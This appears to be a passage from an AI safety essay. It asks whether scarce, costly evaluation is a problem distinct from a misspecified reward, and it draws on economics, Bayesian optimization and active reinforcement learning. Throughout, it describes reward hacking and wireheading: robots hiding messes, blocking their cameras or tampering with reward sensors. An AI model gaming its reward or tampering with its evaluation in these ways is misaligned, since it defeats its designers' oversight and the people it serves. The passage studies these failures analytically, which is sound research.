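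Designers who need only a few evaluations can leave such cases to the user's judgment. They could define U as the user's verdict after an afternoon inspecting the office, with a recording of what the robot did and a chance to ask colleagues whether anything is missing. A careful user will check under the rugs and in the cupboards, even though the definition doesn't mention them. Judging one finished office correctly is easier than writing a fast rule that would judge every possible office correctly.

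The argument changes how a designer should respond to a faulty proxy. Under ordinary training, the designer would naturally look for a better proxy that is just as fast. If an algorithm can learn from rare labels, the designer can choose the objective for its accuracy and deal separately with the time and effort of evaluating it. The objective may still be wrong, since an afternoon's inspection may miss damage that appears a month later. But the designer can then add a visit at one month, which would be impossible if every training episode needed its score immediately.

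### How much evaluation costs

The third argument is that the expense stops mattering once algorithms are good enough. Christiano's essay offers a measure for testing this claim:

cost = N + 1000F

N is the number of episodes, and F is the number of episodes on which the agent receives feedback. One evaluation counts as much as 1,000 episodes. The measure gives the following values for a run of 100,000 episodes.

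| Share of episodes with feedback | Evaluations | Total cost | Episodes it can use at the cost of full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 100.1 million | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10.1 million | About 990,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.1 million | 9.1 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.2 million | About 50 million |

With feedback on 1% of episodes, an algorithm can need up to 91 times as many episodes as it would with full feedback and still break even. An algorithm that discards unlabelled episodes would not break even, because it would need about 10 million episodes to collect the 100,000 labels that full feedback provides. On this measure, its total would be 10 million for the episodes plus 100 million for the labels, or 110 million, which is more than the total for labelling everything. Any saving therefore has to come from what the algorithm learns without labels.

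The last row suggests when the expense of evaluation would stop mattering. With feedback on one episode in 1,000, evaluations make up half the total cost, so reducing them further can save at most that half. In general, if one evaluation costs as much as c episodes, evaluation stops dominating the cost once fewer than one episode in c needs it.

In *Efficient feedback*, another essay, Christiano treats the expense of human judgement as an obstacle that research can reduce. He gives the example of training a system to answer questions. Its designers could train it to imitate answers that people have written, and could reuse those answers for any number of systems. But imitation gives the system no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. Scoring the system's own answers avoids this problem, but the scores apply only to that system and become outdated as its answers change.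 Christiano suggests training an evaluator alongside the system to predict people's ratings. He leaves open whether it should give absolute scores or compare several answers, but he sees an advantage in comparisons because they stay usable as the answers improve, while scores would need constant adjustment.

He wanted cheaper feedback because he believed that methods with more human involvement tend to be easier to control. If such methods are too expensive, developers will choose others. The essay names active and semi-supervised learning as standard research topics that could help, but it notes that the problem is unusual because judgements of what the current system does are scarce, even though ordinary labelled data may be plentiful.

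The best reason to separate costly evaluation from a wrong objective is that a better learner should help only with costly evaluation. A robot rewarded for using bleach will find faster ways to pour it away as it becomes more capable, so its designers need a new objective. But if the reward is correct and the robot rarely sees it, a more capable robot learns more from each evaluation and should behave better, so designers need a more efficient algorithm.

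Efficiency has limits, because a small number of scores contains little information. If inspectors score each episode from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, each score has 11 possible values and carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. A thousand evaluations then carry at most about 3,500 bits, or roughly 430 characters of plain text. That is far too little to list everything a user might care about in an office. A learner has to get most of its knowledge of offices and people from other data and use the evaluations to choose among the remaining possibilities. Whether a few evaluations are enough therefore depends on how much the learner already understands, which the cost measure does not address.

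### A precedent in engineering

Long before anyone discussed the problem in AI safety, engineers were optimizing objectives that they could rarely evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes methods for finding the maximum of a function that can be evaluated only a few hundred times. The limit usually arises because each evaluation takes hours, but it can also come from the price of computing or laboratory materials, or from a person who will tolerate only so many questions, as with the cleaning robot in the litter example. Engineers have used these methods to design systems since the 1960s, and others have since applied them to drug design and to choosing settings for machine-learning programs.

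The method begins by evaluating the objective at a few scattered points. It then fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, which gives a prediction and a range of uncertainty for every point that nobody has tried. The uncertainty disappears at evaluated points, if measurements are free of noise, and grows with distance from them. A second function rates how useful it would be to evaluate each point next. The most common choice is expected improvement:

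EI(x) = E[max(U(x) − U_best, 0)]

U_best is the highest score so far. The optimizer evaluates the point with the highest EI, updates the surrogate, and repeats until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose the best score so far is 0.79. The surrogate predicts 0.80 for one design, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.75 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first has an expected improvement of about 0.011 and the second about 0.023. The optimizer evaluates the second design next, despite its lower predicted score, because that prediction is more uncertain.

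The surrogate is a quick-to-compute approximation of the objective, and the optimizer uses it constantly. But the surrogate only determines where to measure, so it would be odd to call the objective misspecified. If the surrogate's estimate for a design is far too high, the optimizer is likely to select that design, evaluate it and correct the surrogate. A reward model that designers fit once and never update has no such correction. Frazier also covers extensions in which the optimizer can use several information sources that differ in accuracy and cost, and these extensions treat easily obtained signals as Christiano recommends.

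Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, had already extended the approach to learning users' preferences and to hierarchical reinforcement learning. This precedent establishes that optimizing a rarely measured objective is a coherent and familiar problem, but it is weaker evidence that the same methods will work for large AI systems. Frazier says most successful applications involve no more than 20 adjustable quantities. A neural network may have millions or more. Bayesian optimization can also finish by returning the best design it has measured, but a robot in use keeps encountering situations that nobody has evaluated.

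In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried to close this gap for neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had the same concern about cost. They considered it prohibitively expensive to use people directly as the reward function for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they wanted to reduce the feedback by several orders of magnitude. They reported solving complex tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

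### Whether agents treat rewards as evidence

One objection to the separate-source view is that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents maximize reward rather than treat it as evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently capable program could modify its sensors so that they always report 1, which researchers call wireheading. An alternative agent would use the reward to learn about an unknown utility function u, which represents what its designers want, and then maximize u.

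This change alone makes no difference. Everitt and Hutter first consider an agent that takes each reward at face value. After observing reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions with u(s) = r. Its estimate of the utility of s is therefore r, whatever produced the reading, and it chooses the same actions as an agent that maximizes reward. Likewise, a robot that treated every smile as conclusive evidence of a good job would maximize smiles, even if its designers called the smiles information.

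Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has one set of beliefs about which rewards it will observe and another about which states have high utility. It may take an action only if the two assign the same probability to every reward in each state that could result. If the chess program considered tampering with its sensors, it would be almost certain of observing a 1 afterwards but would have no comparable reason to think the resulting state was a win. The probabilities would differ, so the rule would forbid tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule values actions by the states they lead to and has no incentive to wirehead.

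Semi-supervised reinforcement learning answers the objection in another way. It treats the proxy signal as one of the agent's observations, like the position of a desk, rather than as the reward, and an ordinary agent uses its observations to predict reward. Labelled episodes give the agent independent grounds to doubt the signal, which the agent that took the signal at face value lacked. The objection still applies to the full evaluations, because an ordinary agent will try to maximize whatever score it receives from them.

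Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examine how much such independent information helps when some states distort the observed reward. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing contradicts the reading from the shower.

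Their negative result covers agents that know some rewards may be false and try to maximize the true ones. Even if only a few states can distort rewards and the agent can move around freely, there are sets of possible environments in which such an agent does almost as badly as possible. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and n states might be corrupt, its worst-case average loss per step is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 with 100 such states. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using the observed reward as evidence is not a fail-safe solution.

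The result changes if the agent can learn about a state while it is somewhere else. They call this decoupled feedback and count semi-supervised reinforcement learning as an example, since a person can give the agent a careful evaluation of a situation it is not in. Take two states with rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of which corrupts what the agent observes while it is there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1, depending on which reading, if any, is false. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and gets 0 and 1 both times, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

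Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for the case where at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, which the corrupt states are too few to win. If the agent then maximizes its estimate of the true reward, its average loss falls to zero over time.

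### Whether the rare evaluations are true

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that a full evaluation gives the right answer. Amodei and colleagues write of a "reliable but sparse true approval metric", and their account depends as much on the metric being reliable as on it being sparse. If the robot can deceive a careful inspector, it will learn to do so from the labelled episodes.

Part of the reply is that a method that learns well from few evaluations lets designers spend more on making each one correct. Under Christiano's measure, 100,000 episodes with 1,000 ordinary evaluations cost 1.1 million. For the same total, designers could run as many episodes and buy 100 evaluations at ten times the price, with more inspectors and a return visit.

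The decoupled feedback theorem also shows that not every report has to be trustworthy. Designers could, for instance, give the robot its inspection results in the laboratory, where they have checked that nothing interferes with its sensors. But the theorem covers distortion that depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and Everitt and colleagues say that mistakes by the evaluator probably call for different assumptions. For example, if an inspector never lifts the rug, every report gives a hidden mess the same false score, so a majority vote among the reports doesn't correct it.

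The reply also limits the separate-source view to tasks that some procedure can score correctly, however many resources that takes. On this view, a faulty inspection can count as a wrong objective, while a sound inspection that takes too many resources to repeat often is a different problem.

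## The case for a specification problem: the cheap signal is the objective

Designers who can afford one careful inspection per thousand episodes still have 999 episodes without a true score. According to the specification view, the important question is what number they use for those episodes, because the robot will learn to raise it. The argument has three premises:

1. Training optimizes whatever function enters the update.
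2. When full evaluation is costly, the function that enters the update is the cheap signal.
3. Perfect optimization of the cheap signal leads to harm, even with infinite data.

An objective that leads to harm when perfectly optimized fails the perfect-learning test, so a robot trained this way has a misspecified objective. The expense of inspection explains why the designers chose that objective, but it is still wrong.

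The argument is appealing because the designers' reasons for rewarding the absence of visible dirt have no effect on training. It seems odd to attribute the same accident to different sources depending on whether the designers were careless or could not pay for inspections.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide for policymakers, distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, from the design specification, which is the function the designer builds into the system. For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal might be to deliver it on time without breaking anything, and the design might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness. In machine learning, they write, designers typically have to use "only a simplified proxy of what they really want". This fits the view that costly evaluation is a specification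 problem, since a shortage of inspections would be one more reason for the proxy to fall short.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the cheap signal enters the update, which is true only of some training designs. It holds when designers record the cheap signal for every episode, but not when they update only on evaluated episodes or correct the signal with random inspections. The premise about harm also has exceptions, since a signal can differ from the true objective and still have the same best policy.

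### Other causes of wrong objectives in the 2016 paper

The way Amodei and colleagues treat other obstacles to a good objective gives the specification view some support. Their section on reward hacking lists several ways designers end up with a reward that a system can exploit. One is Goodhart's law, as with the bleach, and another is what they call partially observed goals. A cleaning robot's task is to get an office clean, but its camera gives it an imperfect view of only part of the office. The designers have no perfect measure of success, so they reward the robot for how few messes it sees, and it can earn that reward by blocking its camera instead of cleaning.

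The partially observed case is very similar to costly evaluation. In both, the designers know what they want, cannot measure it during training, and settle for something they can measure. Amodei and colleagues note that, in theory, there is always a reward written in terms of the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often depends on complicated events over long periods, which makes it "prohibitively hard to use in practice". So the paper puts a correct but impractical reward under wrong objectives, while giving a correct but costly evaluation its own heading.

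Amodei and colleagues also suggest attributing wrong objectives to general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, such as partial observation, rather than treating each one as a single designer's mistake. The cost of evaluation seems to be another such cause. A supporter of the specification view can therefore accept everything the paper claims about cost and count it as one of the causes of wrong objectives.

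Unlike a robot with a partial view of the office, which may never receive a true score, a robot with a limited evaluation budget receives a few. The parallel is therefore closest when the designers don't use those scores in training.

### Incomplete contracts and unmeasured work

Economists have studied a similar problem between employers and workers. The employer (the principal) wants the worker (the agent) to do something but can pay only for what their contract describes. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) attribute incomplete contracts to unintended errors, difficulty enforcing terms, and the effort of thinking them through and writing them down. They see parallel problems in AI, where designers make errors, some sources of value are hard to measure, and engineering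 costs are high.

A contract term can be easy to write but hard to check. A homeowner can write "do careful work" in a few seconds, but proving in court that a builder was careless may take months. Listing every joint and its tolerance makes checking easier but writing much harder. Likewise, the cleaning robot's designers can state its true objective in a sentence but need hours to apply it. Economists treat a contract that omits such a term as incomplete, whether the term was too hard to write or too hard to check, and the specification view treats a reward the same way. Omissions are a bigger problem in a reward than in a contract, because courts and custom can supply a missing contract term, but training gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out unless it affects something the reward includes.

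Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the critics when the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's time. If the school cannot measure higher-order thinking at all, the best rate of pay for test scores is

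rate = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + risk term)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much the cost of additional effort on one skill rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how much the cost of additional effort on thinking skills rises with effort on thinking skills. The risk term is zero if the test measures basic skills without error. Suppose that B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. Then the best rate is 0.5, half of B₁, even though the test is perfectly accurate.

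In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus for finishing on time. The contractor divides a fixed amount of attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. Any bonus for finishing on time would move all the contractor's attention to speed, and a job done with no attention to the other qualities is worth nothing. A fixed wage works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work and will do a certain amount without a bonus. An untrained robot has no inclination to work, so its designers have less to gain from weakening the reward.

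Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the same difficulty for an AI system. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective covers only J of them. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly, and well-being is extremely hard. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

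Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The best possible state has 5 units of each, a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality can pass through that state, but it continues until it has about 7.07 units of each of those two and none of the others. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this happens with every fixed objective that omits an attribute. Increasing any attribute must eventually require sacrifices that are not worth making, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The damage can exceed any limit if the omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

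The cost of measurement matters in this example because it influences which attributes the designer includes in the objective. Once the designer has fixed the objective, the theorem does not depend on why an attribute is missing.

### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March 2026, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training and draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of finite evaluation and not a fault that engineers can fix. Their main result uses four axioms:

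- The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
- Evaluation captures only K dimensions, with K less than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.

They add an assumption about what the agent behaves as if it were maximizing. Let wᵢ be how much the designer values quality i, and rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent acts on *effective weights*:

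measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the *alignment gap*. It measures how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation instead of on values it has absorbed from the designer. At λ = 0, the evaluation has no influence and the agent shares the designer's values completely.

By Proposition 1, the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, at least when the best division of effort gives some to every quality, and its work is worth less to the designer than it could be. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. Since total effort is fixed, the agent takes effort away from the unmeasured qualities, which have the lowest ratio.

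Take a cleaning robot whose designer cares equally about clean floors and about the safety of people's belongings, so each has a true weight of 0.5. The evaluation measures only the floors and gives them a weight of 1. The robot has one unit of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort that goes into it, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. With an alignment gap of 0.8, the effective weights are

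floors: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

belongings: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

When value grows with the square root of effort, the best plan divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. The robot therefore puts 81 times as much effort into floors as into belongings, or about 99% against 1%, while the designer would have split it evenly. This reduces the value of the work by about 22%, from 0.707 to 0.552. The loss is much smaller when the robot has learned more of the designer's values.

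| Alignment gap λ | Effective weights (floors, belongings) | Division of effort | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 50/50 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 69/31 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 90/10 | 10.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, 0.10 | 99/1 | 21.9% |

Wang and Huang credit Holmstrom and Milgrom with the result that unmeasured work is neglected. They add a way to predict this neglect, the *distortion index* Dᵢ, which is the effective weight divided by the true weight. In the example with a gap of 0.8, the index is 1.8 for floors and 0.2 for belongings. Employers can rarely calculate it for a human worker, but the developers of an AI system can compute how its reward model responds to each quality, ask experts or users how much each quality matters, and rank the risks before anyone uses the system.

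Effort depends on how the indices compare with each other, so their ranking is more reliable than their individual values. Wang and Huang claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, but a fixed threshold of 1 cannot be right in general. If the evaluation in the example gave floors a weight of 0.4 instead of 1, the index for floors would be 0.84, yet the robot would still spend about 95% of its effort on them.

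The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption about effective weights. The formula for the weights assumes that the agent undervalues whatever the evaluation omits, which the four axioms alone do not imply. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that learns only from visible dirt, but it needs separate justification for other training designs.

Cost matters in the paper's further result about agents that use many tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that each pair in a fixed share of the pairs of tools adds another, because the agent can combine the two tools well or badly. If a tenth of the pairs matter, their formula gives at least 14.5 dimensions for 10 tools and at least 595 for 100. If the developers only have the budget to evaluate one dimension per tool, they cover at most 69% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 17% with 100.

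Wang and Huang count what it takes to build and maintain a test for each dimension, whereas Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with the hours a person needs to judge each episode using an existing method. A developer could have a complete evaluation method and still be unable to use it often.

### Coverage and frequency

*Coverage* is the share of what the designer values that an evaluation measures, and *frequency* is how often the evaluation is done. Checking for visible dirt after every episode has high frequency but poor coverage, while spending an afternoon inspecting one office in a hundred has good coverage but low frequency. Wang and Huang's second axiom is that every evaluation has incomplete coverage. They accept that their framework does not apply if K is at least as large as N.

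Their own formula gives a different result for a rare but complete evaluation. Suppose inspectors check a random 1% of episodes, score floors and belongings at their true weights of 0.5 each, and leave every other episode without a score. On average the evaluation gives each quality a weight of 0.005. With a gap of 0.8, both effective weights are

0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.104

The two weights are equal, so the robot divides its effort equally and the designers lose nothing. Changing the inspection rate doesn't affect this division, because it changes both weights by the same proportion. The result changes if the designers use the floor check between inspections.

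| What enters training | Division of effort | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Floors in every episode | 99/1 | 21.9% |
| Both qualities in every episode | 50/50 | None |
| Both qualities in a random 1% of episodes, nothing in the rest | 50/50 | None |
| Both qualities in a random 10% of episodes, floors alone in the rest | 97/3 | 18.8% |

The theorem therefore supports the specification view for robots that train on the cheap signal, but it does not show that infrequent evaluation produces a wrong objective. The calculation assumes that the robot cannot tell which episodes the inspectors will check.

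Wang and Huang consider the related objection that a single reward model could cover every dimension by judging everything an agent does. They reply that a model that outputs a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the model is. But one number is enough if it depends on every quality in the right proportion. A score of 0.5 times floors plus 0.5 times belongings is the designer's own objective, and a robot that maximizes it behaves exactly as the designer wants. The designer has no reason to care about a change that leaves that score the same. A single score does give the robot less information about what it did wrong, which slows learning but doesn't make the objective wrong.

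Holmstrom and Milgrom's model separates coverage from frequency in another way. When tasks do not affect each other's costs and their measurement errors are unrelated, the best rate of pay for task i is

rateᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r Cᵢᵢ σᵢ²)

Here r is the worker's aversion to risk and σᵢ² is the variance of the measurement error, which rises with fewer inspections because the average is noisier. If Bᵢ and Cᵢᵢ are both 1, a variance of 4 lowers the rate to 0.2 for a worker with r = 1. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, r is 0 and the rate stays at 1 for any finite variance. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat an unmeasured task as one with infinite variance, and they prove that the home contractor should receive a fixed wage even if he is indifferent to risk. A reinforcement learner that maximizes its average score resembles the worker who is indifferent to risk, so noisy evaluation doesn't change its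 best policy, but leaving part of the task unmeasured can.

Neither model includes the difficulty that the separate-source view emphasizes, which is learning what earns a high score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker knows how effort affects pay, and Wang and Huang's agent finds its best division of effort exactly. The robot that throws out tomorrow's concert ticket has not yet learned what earns a high score, so a theorem about agents that already know this cannot show whether the robot's mistake is a kind of misspecification.

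*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares two ways of using a small monitoring budget. A tax authority with few auditors can check items at random, or it can announce which items it will certainly check. Random checks may be so unlikely that people cheat on everything, while announced checks at least deter cheating on the announced items. Police who patrol roads and schools that set tests face the same choice.

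For example, suppose police can patrol 10 miles out of 100 and the fine for speeding is 50. If they patrol at random, the expected fine is 5 per mile. A driver who gains 8 per mile from speeding will then speed everywhere, so it is better to announce the patrols and have him obey the limit on those 10 miles. A driver who gains only 3 will obey the limit everywhere under random patrols, but on just 10 miles if the police announce them. In the published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) concludes that the best rules for testing depend on the costs of learning and monitoring. For students who find learning costly, he recommends announcing exactly what the test requires.

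A robot can learn exactly which behaviour the cheap signal covers, but it cannot predict when a full evaluation will come. Rare full evaluations can still fail to deter misbehaviour if it brings a large enough gain in the meantime. A robot trained only on true scores has no such gain, because cheating earns it nothing between evaluations. Designers create the gain if they also reward the robot for visible cleanliness in every episode. The robot can then learn to hide messes despite occasional penalties when evaluations are too rare.

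Updating the objective often can also make up for leaving attributes out of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who can include only a few attributes at once but can change the objective over time. Their method pairs the attribute that currently matters most, relative to the resources it uses, with the one that matters least, and requires the system to keep everything else constant. In the recommendation example, the designer might first include only revenue and diversity, which start at 1 and 7. The system trades diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. The designer then includes only engagement quality and well-being, which move from 1 and 7 to 5 each, raising the total to 20, the highest possible.

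Either objective would have done damage as a permanent goal without the rule against affecting other attributes. Together they reach the best state because the designer reviews the whole situation between objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method converges to an optimum under their assumptions. The method is demanding because the designer must know how much every attribute matters at each update, and it is hard to prevent a system from affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Still, it uses occasional full evaluations, which an argument about a single fixed objective leaves out.

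### Whether any evaluation is complete

Supporters of the specification view can reply that no evaluation is complete. Wang and Huang claim that their second axiom holds for "all realizable evaluation systems", including human ratings and any combination of methods. An inspector who spends an afternoon in an office will miss a loose cable that starts a fire next month, or a document that the robot misfiled. If every evaluation omits something, including the rare ones, the objective is wrong however often the designers run them.

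How much this matters depends on what is missing. If an inspection gives the correct weight to qualities worth 90% of the total and misses one worth 10%, the loss in Wang and Huang's model is only about 0.4%, assuming a gap of 0.8, square-root production and all the measured work treated as one quality. The loss is small because quality in their model can never fall below zero, so the robot can do no worse than neglect what the inspection misses. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute can fall far below its starting point, so a single omission can outweigh everything else. Starting a fire is closer to this second case than neglecting to straighten the chairs, which is a milder omission.

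The reply would also empty the 2016 paper's category of faulty learning. If no objective is ever correct, even the robot that mops an electrical outlet has a specification problem, and a classification that puts every accident under one heading doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Amodei and colleagues must have meant "correct" more loosely, to describe an objective whose perfect optimization would not lead to harm. An afternoon's inspection could meet that standard for some tasks without covering everything a user values.

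### A cause and its effect

The two views may not contradict each other, even for a robot that trains on visible dirt. They conflict only if each accident must be put in exactly one category. An investigator can report that a bridge fell because a beam was too thin, and that the beam was too thin because the builders wanted to save money. Likewise, the robot hid the mess because its objective was wrong, and its objective was wrong because the designers could not afford enough inspections.

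The 2016 paper gives no clear rule for choosing. Its abstract classifies problems by what each one "originates from", which suggests looking for the underlying cause. For the dirt robot, that could be the cost of inspection. Section 2 classifies problems by where in the process things went wrong, which points to the choice of objective. Rudner and Toner avoid the question by listing learning from human feedback as a remedy for misspecification, although the 2016 paper discusses much the same technique under scalable oversight. Rudner and Toner also note that existing remedies are too costly for many systems, so in their account cost helps explain why misspecification persists.

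The causes are easier to tell apart if we ask what would have prevented each accident. A designer who rewards a robot for using bleach because it seems a good measure needs to discover the mistake, and a bigger inspection budget helps only if the designer thinks to check. A designer who rewards the absence of visible dirt to save money already knows the measure is flawed, and either unlimited free inspections or a better cheap signal would solve the problem. Free inspections would also have saved the concert ticket, but that robot was already learning from true answers and had no false measure to replace.

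## Experiments that ration the true reward

More inspections would have saved the concert ticket, which suggests a test of the separate-source view. If scarce evaluation causes accidents in its own right, running more full evaluations should bring a system's behavior in line with what its designers want, with no change to the objective. The specification view predicts that more readings of the dirt sensor will not help a robot that trains only on visible dirt.

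Experimenters can run the test in a simulation, which computes the true reward at every step. They can keep the task and the learning method fixed and vary only how many of those rewards the agent receives.

### Paying to observe a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, is an early formal treatment of the problem. It describes an agent that chooses at every step which action to take and whether to observe the true reward for it. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, including rewards it does not observe, minus a penalty c for each observation. The corridor with two coins belongs to a related family, monitored Markov decision processes, in which the agent may have to do something in its environment, such as pushing a button, before it can observe a reward.

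Krueger and colleagues begin with a simple case called a multi-armed bandit. An agent chooses one of several actions, or arms, in each of n rounds, and every arm pays random rewards around a fixed average that the agent does not know. Regret measures how much the agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm and never paying:

regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + cQ_t) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to observe that reward and 0 if it does not.

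With free observations, regret in the worst case grows in proportion to n^(1/2). With paid ones, it grows in proportion to n^(2/3). A rough calculation for two arms, leaving out constants, shows where the difference comes from. If the arms' averages differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better. When observations are free, each try of the worse arm loses only Δ, so finding out costs about 1/Δ. When each observation costs c, finding out costs about c/Δ². An agent that never finds out can lose up to nΔ. The hardest gap for the agent is the one at which finding out costs as much as not finding out:

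free observations: 1/Δ = nΔ, so Δ = n^(−1/2) and regret is about n^(1/2)

paid observations: c/Δ² = nΔ, so Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and regret is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3)

For a million rounds and c = 1, these formulas give a regret of about 1,000 with free observations and 10,000 with paid ones. With paid observations, the agent buys about 10,000 of them, or one for every hundred rounds. Over a billion rounds it buys about a million, or one for every thousand, and its regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The agent therefore approaches the best behaviour under the true objective while observing a shrinking share of its rewards. In this setting, scarcity slows learning but doesn't change what the agent learns to do, as the separate-source view predicts.

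When an agent in a bandit must pay to observe its reward, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If the agent skips an observation, it starts the next round with the same knowledge and less time to use it, so an observation that wasn't worth buying in one round can't become worth buying in the next. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' assessments cost £5,000 for each additional patient. If the treatments still look almost equally good after 200 patients, another assessment will eventually cost more than its result is worth.

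Standard learning methods are bad at deciding whether to observe the reward. An optimistic agent never pushes the button in the corridor, and Schulze and Evans find the same failure in Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one guess about the rewards from its beliefs and acts as though the guess were true. An agent that takes the rewards as known has no reason to observe them. Agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error also fail. Taking an action and observing its reward always brings c less than taking the same action without observing the reward, so the agent learns to stop observing and then learns nothing more about its rewards.

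Schulze and Evans instead use an agent that plans by simulating possible futures, including some in which it requests information. Their first version requested far too little because the simulated agent did not make good use of the information it received. A second version, which also learned during the simulations, came close to the best possible results on small problems. On larger ones, it outperformed a simpler learner that used rules of thumb to decide when to request information. A shortage of true evaluations can therefore come from the learner as well as the budget, since a badly designed agent may request fewer evaluations than its budget allows.

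A good agent also skips evaluations that could not change its behaviour. Every game of chess passes through the starting position, so a player gains nothing by learning what that position is worth. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment on this principle, a long corridor that forks at the end. The agent has to walk the corridor whatever the rewards there are, so it should query only the rewards of the two states after the fork, and it can behave perfectly under the true objective without knowing most of it.

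### Choosing which rewards to reveal

In both active reinforcement learning and monitored decision processes, an agent must usually reach a state before it can observe the reward there, so a poor result could come from poor exploration instead of a small budget. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, removed this complication by training agents on fixed records of past behaviour, which listed states, actions and the states that followed, but no rewards. A selection rule chose some of the states, and the experimenters filled in the true rewards for actions taken there. The budget is the share of distinct states chosen.

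The agents trained in ten simulated domains. Six were small domains, such as grids and trees, and the other four were simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Asterix. In the main experiments, the learning method recorded every missing reward as zero.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the states. Random selection gives each state an equal chance. Guided selection starts with states that are common in the records and moves towards those that lead to the most valuable states found so far. Greedy search adds one state at a time. For each candidate, it trains a policy with that state's rewards included and gets the policy's true average return (total reward per episode) from an evaluator. The table gives the average returns in three of the small domains, by the share of states with true rewards.

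| Domain | Selection | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Random | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Graph | Guided | 3.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Graph | Greedy search | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| TwoRooms | Random | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
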